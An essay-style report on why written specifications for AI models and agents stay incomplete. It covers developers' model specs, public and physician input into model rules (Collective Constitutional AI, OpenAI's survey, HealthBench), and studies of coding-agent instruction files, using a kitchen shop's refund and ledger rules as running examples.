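This is convenient for the billing clerk. Claude should follow "If the account carries note code B7, do not refund" without needing an explanation, so the shop doesn't have to put its legal affairs into the prompt. But Claude would trust the product manager's original rule in the same way. A 50-dollar limit on quick refunds looks like an ordinary business decision, and Claude would have no reason to suspect that she hadn't spoken to the billing office.

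Mowshowitz thinks the October revision has, if anything, widened the contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character. But the companies have moved closer in one respect, since OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* now also calls for good judgment in situations that instructions don't address. Judgment could help the shop a little. A model might notice an unfamiliar code on an account and ask about it before paying, though it would still need someone to ask.

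### Why specifications stay incomplete

A longer document wouldn't close all these gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the problem with one that economists and legal scholars have long studied, in which one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who may want different things. A contract is supposed to align the two. Ideally, it would specify what the agent must do in every situation that could arise, which *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) calls a complete contingent contract. Real contracts are usually, and perhaps necessarily, incomplete.

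Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the goals people give to AI systems are incomplete in the same way contracts are. What the designer specified always differs from what the designer, the user and other affected people value. They were writing about reward functions, the numerical scores that guide a system's training, before companies steered models with pages of prose. The argument applies to prose at least as well, since a system prompt looks much more like a contract than a reward function does.

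People can work under incomplete contracts because law and custom supply terms that nobody wrote down. Suppose the kitchen shop hires a new support clerk, who finds the code B7 on an account. Her contract doesn't mention note codes, but she knows that offices enter them for a reason, she can ask a coworker, and she expects trouble if she guesses wrong. If the matter went to court, a judge might well find that her job included asking.

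An AI agent has to rely on its developer's defaults and its training to fill gaps in its instructions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed research on AI that could interpret an incomplete instruction using the surrounding norms, as people do. Language models have since made good progress with general norms, and can often infer what an employer would take for granted. A coworker who can answer questions about the particular workplace is harder to replace, although a deployer can give an agent a way to ask the billing office.

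OpenAI similarly compares the Spec to a written constitution, which can't anticipate every case and so also needs rulings and clarifications. Courts make such rulings when somebody brings them a dispute. OpenAI hears about many failures through its own testing and from the public, but nobody is likely to tell it about a 38-dollar refund. If someone did, adding a sentence to the Spec would be the wrong remedy, because B7 could mean something else at another shop.

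### A stress test of model specs

Researchers can find gaps in the developers' own texts without visiting a workplace. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a way to do this. The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a model to put one value ahead of another, as when respecting a user's choice conflicts with protecting the user from harm. They tested 12 leading models and scored how strongly each answer favored each value. The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios, nearly a quarter of the total.

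Disagreement between models was a good sign of problems in the spec's text. In scenarios where models disagreed strongly, they violated the spec 5 to 13 times as often as elsewhere. The researchers found principles that contradict each other, wording that different models interpret differently, and passages too coarse to separate a good answer from a mediocre one. Model families also differed systematically in which values they favored, so part of the character a deployer gets isn't described in any published text.

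The figure of nearly a quarter is a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to be difficult. Some disagreement is also expected among models from companies with different goals. The method is still attractive as a tool for authors, because it shows them which passages to clarify and is mostly automated.

The test would not find the fault in the refund rule, because it detects instructions that models interpret differently, and this rule is clear. Given the shop's system prompt and the request about the kettle lid, all 12 models would probably pay the refund.

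### How much the developer should write

The developer knows the model in a way that deployers can hardly match. The Spec used to advise models to show their work before answering a difficult calculation. According to OpenAI, newer models learn to do this in training, so the advice is no longer needed. A deployer with the same line in its system prompt would have had to find out by experiment that it was unnecessary.

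Having the developer write the general rules also makes behavior more consistent, so people who use several applications can expect roughly the same honesty from each. A small company that deploys an agent to sell kettles doesn't have to write its own policy on suicide or bomb-making. Some limits also need an author whom the deployer can't overrule, although people disagree about how far that authority should go, as in Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon.

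Another advantage is that the public can scrutinize the rules. Lawfare points out that Claude's constitution seems to invite review by users and the public, while most AI companies keep their system prompts private. When OpenAI moved its rule on side effects, Mowshowitz could see the change and object to it within a week. NEDA had no comparable notice of the change to Tessa. But public scrutiny, like xAI's internal review, works best on problems visible in the text.

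Because the developer doesn't know local norms, it should keep most of its rules easy to override, as OpenAI does, and tell deployers clearly when a default changes. It should still write just as much about the things it does know. The release notes list four revisions of the Spec between September 2025 and August 2026. A fifth, in October, removed most of the guidance on style, so deployers who had relied on it now have to decide whether to write their own.

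Developers could also get more help from people who do the work their models are used for. Mowshowitz's main complaint about the October revision is that many of its new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they teach little about difficult cases. OpenAI wants examples of difficult conflicts. Nurses, claims adjusters and billing clerks deal with such conflicts every week, and collecting a few hundred examples from them would be cheap compared with training a model.

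According to Newsroom America, OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work. This division matches what each party is likely to know, as long as the company that builds the application counts as a single party, which the kitchen shop doesn't. Its billing clerk is neither the developer nor the user, so she has no rank in the chain of command. The product manager's instructions carry the whole company's authority, even if the manager hasn't consulted anyone else there.

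## Public surveys and physician-written criteria

Like the billing clerk, nearly everyone outside a model developer has no say in its rules, even people who know a great deal about the situations its models are used in. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to include some of them. In 2023, about 1,000 Americans proposed rules for an Anthropic chatbot and voted on them. In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge sample answers, and it had 262 physicians write criteria for good answers to health questions.

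### Rules by vote

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran the first experiment because a small number of developers set the values of AI models with little public input, according to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*. The Collective Intelligence Project had been looking for ways to let the public shape AI. It was drawn to a training method that steers a model through written principles, according to its *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*.

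Constitutional AI trains a model using a list of principles such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive." During training, the model produces pairs of responses, and the principles determine which response in each pair counts as better. Changing the list can change the model's behavior, so the list is an obvious place for public input.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the public's list was made. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender, income and geography, but not race, which the company's tools could not track. The researchers screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add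 their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants had to cast 30 votes before they could write one themselves. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything irrelevant, which left 275 statements. Some of the rejected statements were clear, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", which they dropped because the model had no means of reporting anything. Following it would have required a new tool and permission to use it, but the experiment could change only the list of principles.

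Polis sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions, one nearly twice as large as the other. To keep the larger group from dominating, the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement:

score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

A statement that 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed with would score 0.72, just below the cutoff of 0.723. The researchers chose that cutoff only so that the public's list would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own list. They then merged similar statements and reworded the rest, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

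*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cautions that this process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly answers this objection, because it excludes any statement that either group dislikes. But it protects only the groups that Polis finds. People who have had an eating disorder, for example, might be scattered across both groups, and the scoring would not protect them.

Selecting for agreement also removes the disputed questions, which are what a company most needs help with. The researchers' starting statements included one about prioritizing marginalized communities and another about protecting free speech even when the content is offensive. Neither appears among the 75 principles in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Some of the principles that do appear give almost no guidance, such as preferring the response with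 "the most good qualities" or the one that is "most acceptable".

About half of the ideas in the public's list overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's list put more weight on objectivity and tended to describe good behavior, where Anthropic's prohibited bad behavior. The public also asked for responses that show understanding of people with disabilities and adapt to their needs. Anthropic had a rule against discrimination but nothing specific about accessibility, so the vote revealed a concern that the developer's staff had missed.

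The public also left out topics that Anthropic covered. Anthropic's list has a rule against offering medical advice, with an exception for general questions about biology and medicine, and similar rules about law and finance. None of the public's 75 principles deals with giving medical, legal or financial advice. Only one principle, that the model should ask for clarification if it is unsure what the question is, contains an "if". This is partly because every statement had to become an instruction for choosing between responses. Still, conditional requirements are as rare here as in the developers' prompts that Yang and colleagues examined.

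To test the list, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their principles. The models scored about equally on language and math tests, and people who chatted with both found little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. On a test of social stereotypes, the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer.

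Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles, and they wrote some of their test questions specifically to bring out differences. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. For example, they didn't ask voters whether the public's principle of going along with questions "without filter" should take priority over its principle against encouraging unlawful acts, or the reverse.

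The experiment showed that a developer can train a model on principles from the public without making it worse on standard tests, but the experiment had little effect on Anthropic's products. According to *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025), the company adopted only one of the publicly chosen principles in its later models. The constitution it published in January 2026 is a very different kind of document.

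### OpenAI's survey

McDermott's experts could spot a bad computer configuration more easily than they could state the rule it broke. OpenAI relied on the same ability when it asked the public about its Model Spec. It mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people in February 2025, and that August it reported a survey of about the same size in *Collective alignment* (2025).

About a third of the participants lived in the United States. Everyone had to be able to read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language. They did not read the Spec. OpenAI showed each of them 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree, with four possible responses to each. Participants ranked the responses, gave their reasons, scored criteria that OpenAI had prepared, and wrote their own.

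OpenAI then had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, use the Spec to rank the same responses. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker support for the Spec than it appears. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec leaves room for interpretation and that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it applied the text. Participants may therefore have partly agreed with the people whose preferences shaped the model, rather than with the Spec. OpenAI also chose the prompts, so participants couldn't raise subjects the company hadn't thought of.

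The researchers tried two ways of turning the rankings into rules. In one, a model looked for disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec and kept those that brought rankings based on the Spec closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked them against the reasons participants had given. The researcher inferred that participants wanted the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed. Neither method included asking the participants whether the drafts matched what they had meant.

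The drafts then went to OpenAI's internal reviewers, who weighed them against safety policy, product plans and risks that don't show up in a single conversation. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the results, gives the wording of one change they adopted. The Spec already allowed general persuasive political content. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) clarifies this rule by allowing content for "an unspecified or broad audience" and adding that this applies whatever the topic, politician or party.

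The reviewers did not adopt two more substantial requests. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports substantial support among participants for political content tailored to particular people, which OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. This is a good reason, because a participant who ranks one letter to one voter isn't prompted to consider the effect of ten million such letters. Many participants also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI put off until it had done more research and product work.

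Later events showed that the survey settled little. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica. When critics objected, he replied that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in Fortune. In March 2026, OpenAI dropped the plan. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) cites concerns among investors and internal teams about safety measures. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) adds that in tests, developers had trouble removing references to bestiality and incest. OpenAI may well have been right to stop, but the views of investors and staff decided the matter.

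### What 262 physicians wrote

OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of how well models answer health questions, in May 2025, three months before it published the survey. National Law Review's *HealthBench* reports that physicians from 26 specialties, with experience practicing in 60 countries, helped define what the test should measure, wrote the criteria and checked the automatic grading against human judgment.

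The test has 5,000 realistic conversations, on subjects from chest pain to routine checkups. According to TechRound, the physicians' checklists contain 48,562 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth up to ten points, or carries a penalty if the answer would mislead the user. The model GPT-4.1 grades the answers, and each conversation gets a score from 0 to 1.

A checklist like this is a behavioral specification for a single conversation, and the format suits what practitioners know. Suppose a user asks how to lose ten pounds before a wedding and mentions in passing that she was once treated for anorexia. A physician reading this can add a penalty for any answer that contains a calorie target. Cass needed that rule for Tessa, and the physician can write it without first identifying "users with a history of eating disorders" as a category.

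Physicians do not always agree, so OpenAI also released a stricter version called HealthBench Consensus. According to AiNews, it keeps a criterion only if a majority of the physicians who reviewed it thought it appropriate for the conversation. The drop from 5,000 conversations to 3,671 in this version is only a rough sign of disagreement, because it doesn't show how many criteria failed or how close the votes were.

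OpenAI reported that seven of its models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 32% and 60% on the full test, but between 83% and 93% on the Consensus version. These models were already good at what several physicians could agree on, and they lost most of their points on the remaining criteria. Some of those criteria probably reflect one doctor's habits, and others may be exceptions that only one specialist on the panel had come across.

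A majority vote removes both kinds. This is acceptable for a test, whose authors want criteria that nobody will dispute, but voting is a poor way to collect exceptions. If the kitchen shop's staff voted on the B7 rule, it would probably lose because most of them have never heard of the code. When only one person makes a factual claim, an author would do better to ask that person how they know.

The physicians' authority was also limited. They decided what a good answer looks like, but OpenAI decided how much a low score should matter when it released a model.

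### The public's criteria

In January 2026, OpenAI published a similar set of criteria from the public. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the August survey, in which participants rated criteria for each prompt from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). The cleaned dataset has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. OpenAI suggested some of the criteria, and participants wrote the rest.

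The criteria often conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted the model to leave out moral and religious commentary, while others wanted it to include the Islamic context. For a shorter version, the researchers kept up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. They acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

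They then asked 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, to rank fresh answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers averaged everyone's rankings, the match rose to about 75%. The criteria therefore predict the group's average preferences fairly well but individual preferences poorly.

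The public's criteria also differ in kind from what a practitioner would write. In one prompt, a user wants to adopt a child from Guatemala with forged documents and bribes. Under the short list, the model should give no instructions for forgery, explain the legal risks and the harm to the child, avoid making bribery seem normal, and recommend an expert in Guatemalan adoption law. These instructions are sensible and most people would agree with them, but the last one leaves the legal details to the expert. An adoption lawyer could have added which authority to contact and whether a foreigner can currently adopt from Guatemala.

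*Power to the People?* (2022) argues that people outside the design team have knowledge, expertise and interests that are essential to AI development. In these projects, the public was best at saying what it values and what it objects to, such as answers that ignore disabled users, while physicians could say when a general rule stops applying. A developer that surveys the public about medical exceptions will get vague answers, but if it asks only physicians, it may never learn that patients find its chatbot condescending.

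Neither survey respondents nor the physicians who write general criteria know how a particular workplace operates. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, a researcher who works on another set of medical tests said that HealthBench complements those tests because it covers situations outside health systems. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to sort patients' messages. Members of the public might ask that it be kind and say that it is an AI, and a cardiologist could list the symptoms that make a message urgent. Neither would know that nobody reads this hospital's cardiology inbox on weekends, so urgent weekend messages have to go to the ward's phone. A ward nurse knows this, so the hospital would still need to ask her even if it had a list of criteria from 60 countries.

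Some researchers want model developers to rely more on professional standards. *Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes that a model working as a tutor should follow the professional ethics of teaching, and one working as a mediator should be fair and impartial. Such standards could save deployers from writing down what every member of a profession knows, but deployers would still have to explain their own procedures, such as how a hospital handles its inbox.

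### Participation without power

Participatory design is a tradition of designing systems with the people who will use them or live with the results. Many of its researchers would be unimpressed by all three projects. They usually cite Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation," which *Going public* (2023), a study of public participation at commercial AI labs, traces to public planning. *The Right to AI* (2025) describes the ladder's eight rungs. At the bottom are manipulation and therapy, which only educate or "cure" people. Next come informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called tokenism because people may speak but cannot make anyone act on what they say. Partnership and citizen control are near the top.

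*The Right to AI* classifies ordinary AI practice as informing or consultation at best. *The urban right to AI* (2026) counts user surveys and one-off consultations as tokenism unless they come with enforceable rights to influence the result. By that standard, OpenAI's survey was consultation. Anthropic's experiment ranked higher for one research model, because the votes determined most of that model's principles, but not for the models Anthropic sold.

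HealthBench is harder to place on the ladder. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) describes another scheme, by Sloane and colleagues, which divides participation into work, consultation and justice. Justice means a lasting relationship in which a community helps decide whether a system should exist. The physicians' participation was mostly work, though it was skilled and shaped the test in detail.

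Some critics object to who sets the agenda. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) argues that most participation in AI takes the technology for granted and only asks people to suggest small improvements, while companies benefit from appearing to have consulted them. The vote on Anthropic's principles fits this description fairly well. Participants could say how a chatbot should talk, but the researchers removed a proposal about what it should be able to do, and nobody asked whether Anthropic should build it.

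Others doubt that there is a common view to find. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which analyzes a collection of people's preferences about AI, calls the search for one correctly aligned model "an illusion of consensus" and argues that AI companies exercise unaccountable private power. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists practical obstacles, including shifts in public opinion, biased selection of participants and the difficulty of combining views on polarizing issues. It concludes that developers have explored democratic methods but don't seem to have meaningfully adopted them.

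In reply to some of these objections, OpenAI says that consequential changes need more deliberation and expert input, because participants judged each behavior in isolation and did not, for example, weigh erotica against children's safety. It calls the survey an early experiment and concedes that a process with many automated parts may not be legitimate enough. It also published the data so that outsiders can check its conclusions. It wants to let users adjust their own models because no single set of defaults will suit everyone. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* also supports this idea. OpenAI says that public feedback has led to many changes in the Spec since 2024. *Positive Alignment* calls such projects the clearest existing ways for public deliberation to shape model behavior.

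The reply justifies keeping the final decision on issues such as targeted political persuasion, where the main danger can't be seen in any single conversation. It doesn't explain why participants couldn't read the proposed changes. Showing 1,000 people a few paragraphs would have cost little compared with the survey itself, and it would have caught misreadings. OpenAI could also let participants choose some of the prompts, or commit in advance to following the public's choice on certain low-risk defaults. *The urban right to AI* goes further, recommending rights to audit a system, contest its decisions and trigger a pause.

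How much power participants need depends on why the author is asking them. A product manager who wants to know what B7 means can ask the billing clerk and write down the answer without giving the clerk a vote. But when people disagree about whether a chatbot should write erotica, just asking them leaves the decision with whoever already had it.

Even experts who contribute only facts need some power to revise their contributions, because facts go out of date. Medical guidelines change, and some of the 48,562 criteria will eventually be wrong. The Decoder notes that OpenAI made the test data public, so a physician who finds an outdated criterion can point it out. But she can't correct it in OpenAI's copy, and the company has no obligation to ask her again.

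## Instruction files written by software teams

Software developers write instructions for agents that work on their own code, and they can change those instructions whenever they like. They can include what they know about the code, such as which tests are slow and which script caused trouble last spring. A ward nurse who knows that nobody reads the cardiology inbox on weekends usually has no way to put this into an agent's instructions. If local knowledge were all an author needed, developers' specifications should be very good.

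In *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files*, Sharma (2026) found that the number of files named AGENTS.md in public GitHub projects grew about 70-fold between August 2025 and November 2026. Sharma attributes this growth to developers giving agents tasks that take hours. Because they no longer watch and correct each step, they write their rules down beforehand.

### What teams write down

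Suppose the kitchen shop has a few developers who maintain its payment software. Their instruction file might include these lines:

A software team's instruction file might tell an agent to install packages with uv, not pip, and to run only the tests for the part it changed, because the full set takes 25 minutes.

Conventions
- Store amounts of money as whole cents.

Never
- Do not run rebuild_ledger.py on the first three
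  working days of a month.
```

An agent could work out most of this for itself. It could learn from the existing code how the team's software stores amounts of money and which program the team uses to install packages (ready-made code from other people), and it could find out how long the tests take by running them all. But it couldn't work out the last rule. The accountants close the previous month's books on those three days, and running the script then changes the figures while they are adding them up. The developers know this because one of them once ran the script during those days.

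*Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) sorts the contents of 3,387 instruction files from 1,000 GitHub projects into 16 categories, such as commands for building and testing, code style, and lists of things to do or avoid. Neglected subjects included security, performance, upkeep and ownership, meaning who is responsible for which part of the code. An agent with doubts about a script therefore often can't learn from the file whom to ask.

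Many projects keep separate files for different brands of agent. Among the more popular projects with any instruction file, 42.2% had at least two kinds. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of sections on the same subject and found that the guidance diverged in 16.1% of them. In Dawarich, an app that records where its users have been, AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md name different programs for checking the format of JavaScript code. Some of these differences may be deliberate, but two developers with different agents could end up reformatting each other's work, even though people who know the project wrote both files.

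Errors in these files matter because agents tend to follow what the files say. According to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code puts CLAUDE.md directly after the system prompt, with a note that its instructions override any default behavior and that the model must follow them exactly. The model sees the code only later, as tool output. A line such as "Use print() for progress messages" may have started as a description of the code at the time. If the team later changes its method, the description becomes false, but the agent still tends to obey it as a command. Even a well-informed author can therefore mislead an agent if the file isn't kept up to date.

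### Whether the files help

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether instruction files help agents complete programming tasks. They used two sets of Python tasks. One was an existing set of 300 problems from 11 popular projects whose developers had not written an instruction file. The researchers built the other from 138 bug fixes and new features in 12 less-known projects whose developers had written one. An agent succeeded if the code passed a set of tests after its changes.

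The researchers tested four combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2. Each combination attempted every task both without an instruction file and with one that a model had generated from the code. On the second set of tasks, each also used the developers' own file.

Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the popular projects and by 2% on the others, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the difference between the developers' files and the generated ones was. Generated files also raised the cost of running the agents by 20% on the popular projects and 23% on the others, and the developers' files raised it by only slightly less.

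The files did affect the agents' behavior. Agents used uv 1.6 times per task on average when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. With a file, they also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains the extra cost. Many files describe the project's layout, as makers of agents recommend, but these descriptions seem to have been useless. Agents with an instruction file did not reach the relevant code any sooner than agents without one.

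A model that writes an instruction file from the code can include only what another agent could find in the same code. This may be why files from stronger models weren't consistently better. Shanto and colleagues compared generated instructions with what developers had written on the same subjects. Of 278 passages, the generated text fully preserved the developers' intent in 19.4% and partly preserved it in 61.2%. In the partial cases, it could keep the general purpose but lose individual requirements and conditions. The generator was GPT-4o-mini, a small and old model, so a current one would probably do better with any information available to it.

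Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that an instruction file should contain only specific instructions that go beyond what is in the codebase, such as unusual conventions. They also advise teams to evaluate a file rigorously before adopting it. The first piece of advice is sound, and by following it the shop would remove the line about whole cents from its file and keep the rule about the ledger.

The second is hard to apply to a rule that prevents rare accidents. Suppose one programming task in 1,000 would lead an agent to run the ledger script on a forbidden day. A set of 138 tasks has only about a 13% chance of including such a task. Even if it did, the agent would be working in a test environment where no accountants would be affected, and its code could still pass every test.

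Conventions raise a similar problem. For the second set, the researchers wanted tests that any correct solution would pass, so a solution that ignored the team's style would often have counted as a success. They also had a model turn vague requests into detailed task descriptions, which may have given agents some of the information they would otherwise need from the file. The researchers acknowledge that they measured only task completion, and they suggest studying security and efficiency in further work.

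A team that deleted every line without a measurable benefit would delete the ledger rule, so it would do better to judge such a line by the accident it is meant to prevent. If the accident is serious, an engineer should make the script refuse to run on those days because, as Sharma points out, nothing forces an agent to follow an instruction file.

In a smaller experiment, a line of local knowledge did seem to make a difference, although instruction files again had no measurable effect on how many tasks the agents solved. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, gave Codex 17 tasks from three projects and Claude Code 15 of the same tasks. An experiment this small could easily miss a moderate effect. Khatri examined the near misses and attributes them to faulty programming rather than missing facts about the project.

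But one of the three files warned that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With that file, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67, and finished about 23% sooner. Khatri noticed this pattern after the fact, in five tasks, and Codex showed nothing similar, so it is only suggestive. It also contrasts with the higher costs that Gloaguen and colleagues measured. Both findings could be right, since telling an agent to test more raises costs and warning it about slow tests lowers them.

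### An agreement nobody wrote down

The developer who wrote the ledger rule remembered causing an accident. Teams are less likely to write down what everyone on the project does without thinking.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAXIS*, studied how agents fail on specialized software. An agent running on the model DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 19.1% of the test tasks. Giving it the source code of every component that the correct solution depends on raised its success rate by only about a fifth, to roughly 23%. Having the agent explore the project and summarize what it learned about those components added very little.

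In one failed task, the agent had to write a function that sets up a document search system. The system converts each passage and each user's question into a list of numbers, then looks for passages whose numbers are close to the question's. Another part of the project puts every question into a standard template before converting it. The passages need the same template, or their numbers won't match the questions' properly, but the agent converted the passages without it.

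It also overlooked a second agreement, that new code in this project must register its language model in a shared directory, because other components read the model from there. If no model is registered, they switch to a default one without warning.

The agent's code ran without errors but failed every test. Its recorded reasoning doesn't suggest that anything might be missing, and the agent never searched for either agreement. The document search in the purchasing experiment by Kirchdorfer and colleagues missed the finance policy for a similar reason. Telling an agent to ask when it is unsure doesn't help if it hasn't detected that something is missing.

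Jiang and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that such knowledge exists only in developers' minds. Anyone can read the code that puts questions into the template, but no document states that the passages have to match. A team member could explain this in one sentence, as the billing clerk could explain B7.

The researchers' remedy, PRAXIS, depends on the code containing traces of the agreement. They remove the contents of existing functions and have an agent write new ones. Software compares how the two versions behave, and the agent turns the differences into notes. PRAXIS attaches each note to the code it concerns and automatically shows it to any agent that later opens that code. Agents with these notes solved 16.7% more tasks than agents using the best competing method.

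This is close to how McDermott improved R1, except that the original code takes the place of the experts who corrected R1's diagrams. It takes none of the developers' time. However, an agent could practice on the shop's payment software for a year without learning when the accountants close their books, because no function behaves differently on those days, so someone still has to get those dates from accounting.

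### Writing for an agent and for a colleague

People seem to sense that an agent won't fill the gaps in their instructions. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, asked 16 professionals, all early adopters of AI, to write two specifications for a long project, one for an AI and one for a human colleague.

Participants gave the colleague a "compass", meaning the goals, the reasons for them and plenty of freedom in how to reach them. They gave the AI "railway tracks", with step-by-step instructions, criteria for judging the result, selected background material and points where it had to stop and report. They believed that an AI follows instructions literally, can't tell which parts matter most and will press on regardless. They also felt free to give the AI far more material than a person, and one said they would not give a person 5,000 files.

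One participant wanted help exploring a new product based on AI-generated content, and wrote one version of the request for a colleague and another for an AI. The AI's version contained everything in the colleague's, plus a long note. In the note, the participant told the AI to report at least once a day on what it had learned, where it was stuck and whether it had changed its mind, to ask whenever it felt uncertain, and never to make assumptions. Most of these are habits one would expect of any competent colleague, which is presumably why the participant left them out of the colleague's version.

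The longer text helps because a developer writing for an agent may spell out the agreement about templates, which she would expect a new coworker to pick up in the first month. But she can spell out only what comes to mind. A coworker would also ask questions, which might remind her of the rest. The participants wanted an AI that would likewise examine the request, point out ambiguities and object to unclear goals before it started work.

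Petridis and colleagues suggest that an AI should first produce a rough draft and do a quick test run of the whole project, partly to expose constraints the author hadn't thought of. This seems promising because McDermott's experts remembered a lot once they saw a wrong diagram.

Nobody carried out the 32 specifications, so the study can't show that detailed instructions work better than general direction. It records what experienced users believed about the models they knew, and some of those beliefs may already be out of date. Gloaguen and colleagues found that extra instructions made agents do more work without solving noticeably more tasks, which is a reason to doubt that more detail helps.

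### Why the files keep growing

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, traced 247,694 instructions through the edit histories of instruction files in 1,867 projects. The number of instructions in a file grew by an average of 226% over the file's lifetime, and the median file had 39 instructions at last count. The instructions also got longer.

Developers rarely deleted instructions one at a time. About two-thirds of the deleted instructions disappeared in rewrites that removed at least three-quarters of a file at once. After these rewrites, the files grew again, by 4.8% per edit compared with 2.8% before. However, Shanto and colleagues found only one recorded modification for 40.4% of the files whose histories they analyzed, so many teams apparently write a file and then leave it alone.

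The older an instruction was, the less likely anyone was to delete it. Chakrabarti thinks this is because people forget why it is there. Removing a line without knowing its purpose might bring back an old problem. Testing the agent without the line may not show whether it is safe to delete, because two instructions may guard against the same problem. Removing either one would then seem harmless, but removing both would do damage. To be certain, a developer would have to test every combination of instructions, which is about 550 billion for a file with 39.

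Old instructions might instead survive because they are good, and developers deleted the bad ones early. Chakrabarti tested a version of this explanation and found that it fit the data worse. Developers were also 1.33 times as likely to delete their own instructions as other people's, as one would expect if knowing the reason for an instruction matters.

Programmers have long dealt with this problem by writing comments, which are notes in the code that the computer skips but the next person can read. Chakrabarti tried the same for instructions. In the main experiment, one model maintained a prompt over 51 rounds, and another used it to do writing tasks with hidden requirements. The first model learned about the requirements only through vague reports of failures. In one version, the first model could note beside each instruction which failure had led to it, the suspected cause and whether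 the instruction had worked. The model doing the tasks never saw these notes.

Recording reasons in comments kept the prompt short but didn't make the hidden requirements much easier to discover. The prompt with comments ended up 1.4% longer than a reference prompt that stated the requirements, compared with 211% longer without comments. Both versions met only 44% of the hidden requirements, while the reference prompt met nearly 86%.

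A smaller test used real instruction files, with reasons that a model had reconstructed from each project's history. Agents using the original files met 42.1% of the requirements. A model that could read the reasons deleted 17% of the instructions, and agents using those shortened files met 44.2%. The projects' own maintainers had cut about three-quarters of the instructions in their rewrites, and agents using those files met 37.5%. The model's cuts therefore did no harm and may have helped slightly, while the maintainers' rewrites probably removed things the agents needed.

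Only 0.9% of the instructions in the 1,867 projects came with a reason. The shop could add one to its file in a single line: "Accounting closes the books on these days. Ask them before you delete this rule." This would help a new developer who has never heard of the accident. It would also help if the shop used a model to tidy up the file by judging instructions on the results of ordinary tasks, because this rule would appear useless. Chakrabarti warns that automated deletion will sometimes remove an instruction with a real purpose, and recommends keeping a person involved and excluding anything relevant to safety.

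Anthropic's staff seem to be ideal authors, since they know both the model and the workplace. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) describes how AI has changed work at the company. The company had a few hundred instructions for its agents in July 2025 and 8,500 within a year, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic Wrote 8,500 Rules for Its AI* (Illingworth, 2026).

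Illingworth notes that Anthropic did not publish the instructions, so outsiders can't tell how many are duplicates, how many are out of date or how many an agent reads at a time. Part of the growth must reflect agents doing more work. By August 2026, employees' interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Wilmers and colleagues also found that reading everything their agents produce would take even non-technical employees half the work week. Employees with that much to read are unlikely to go back over last year's instructions.

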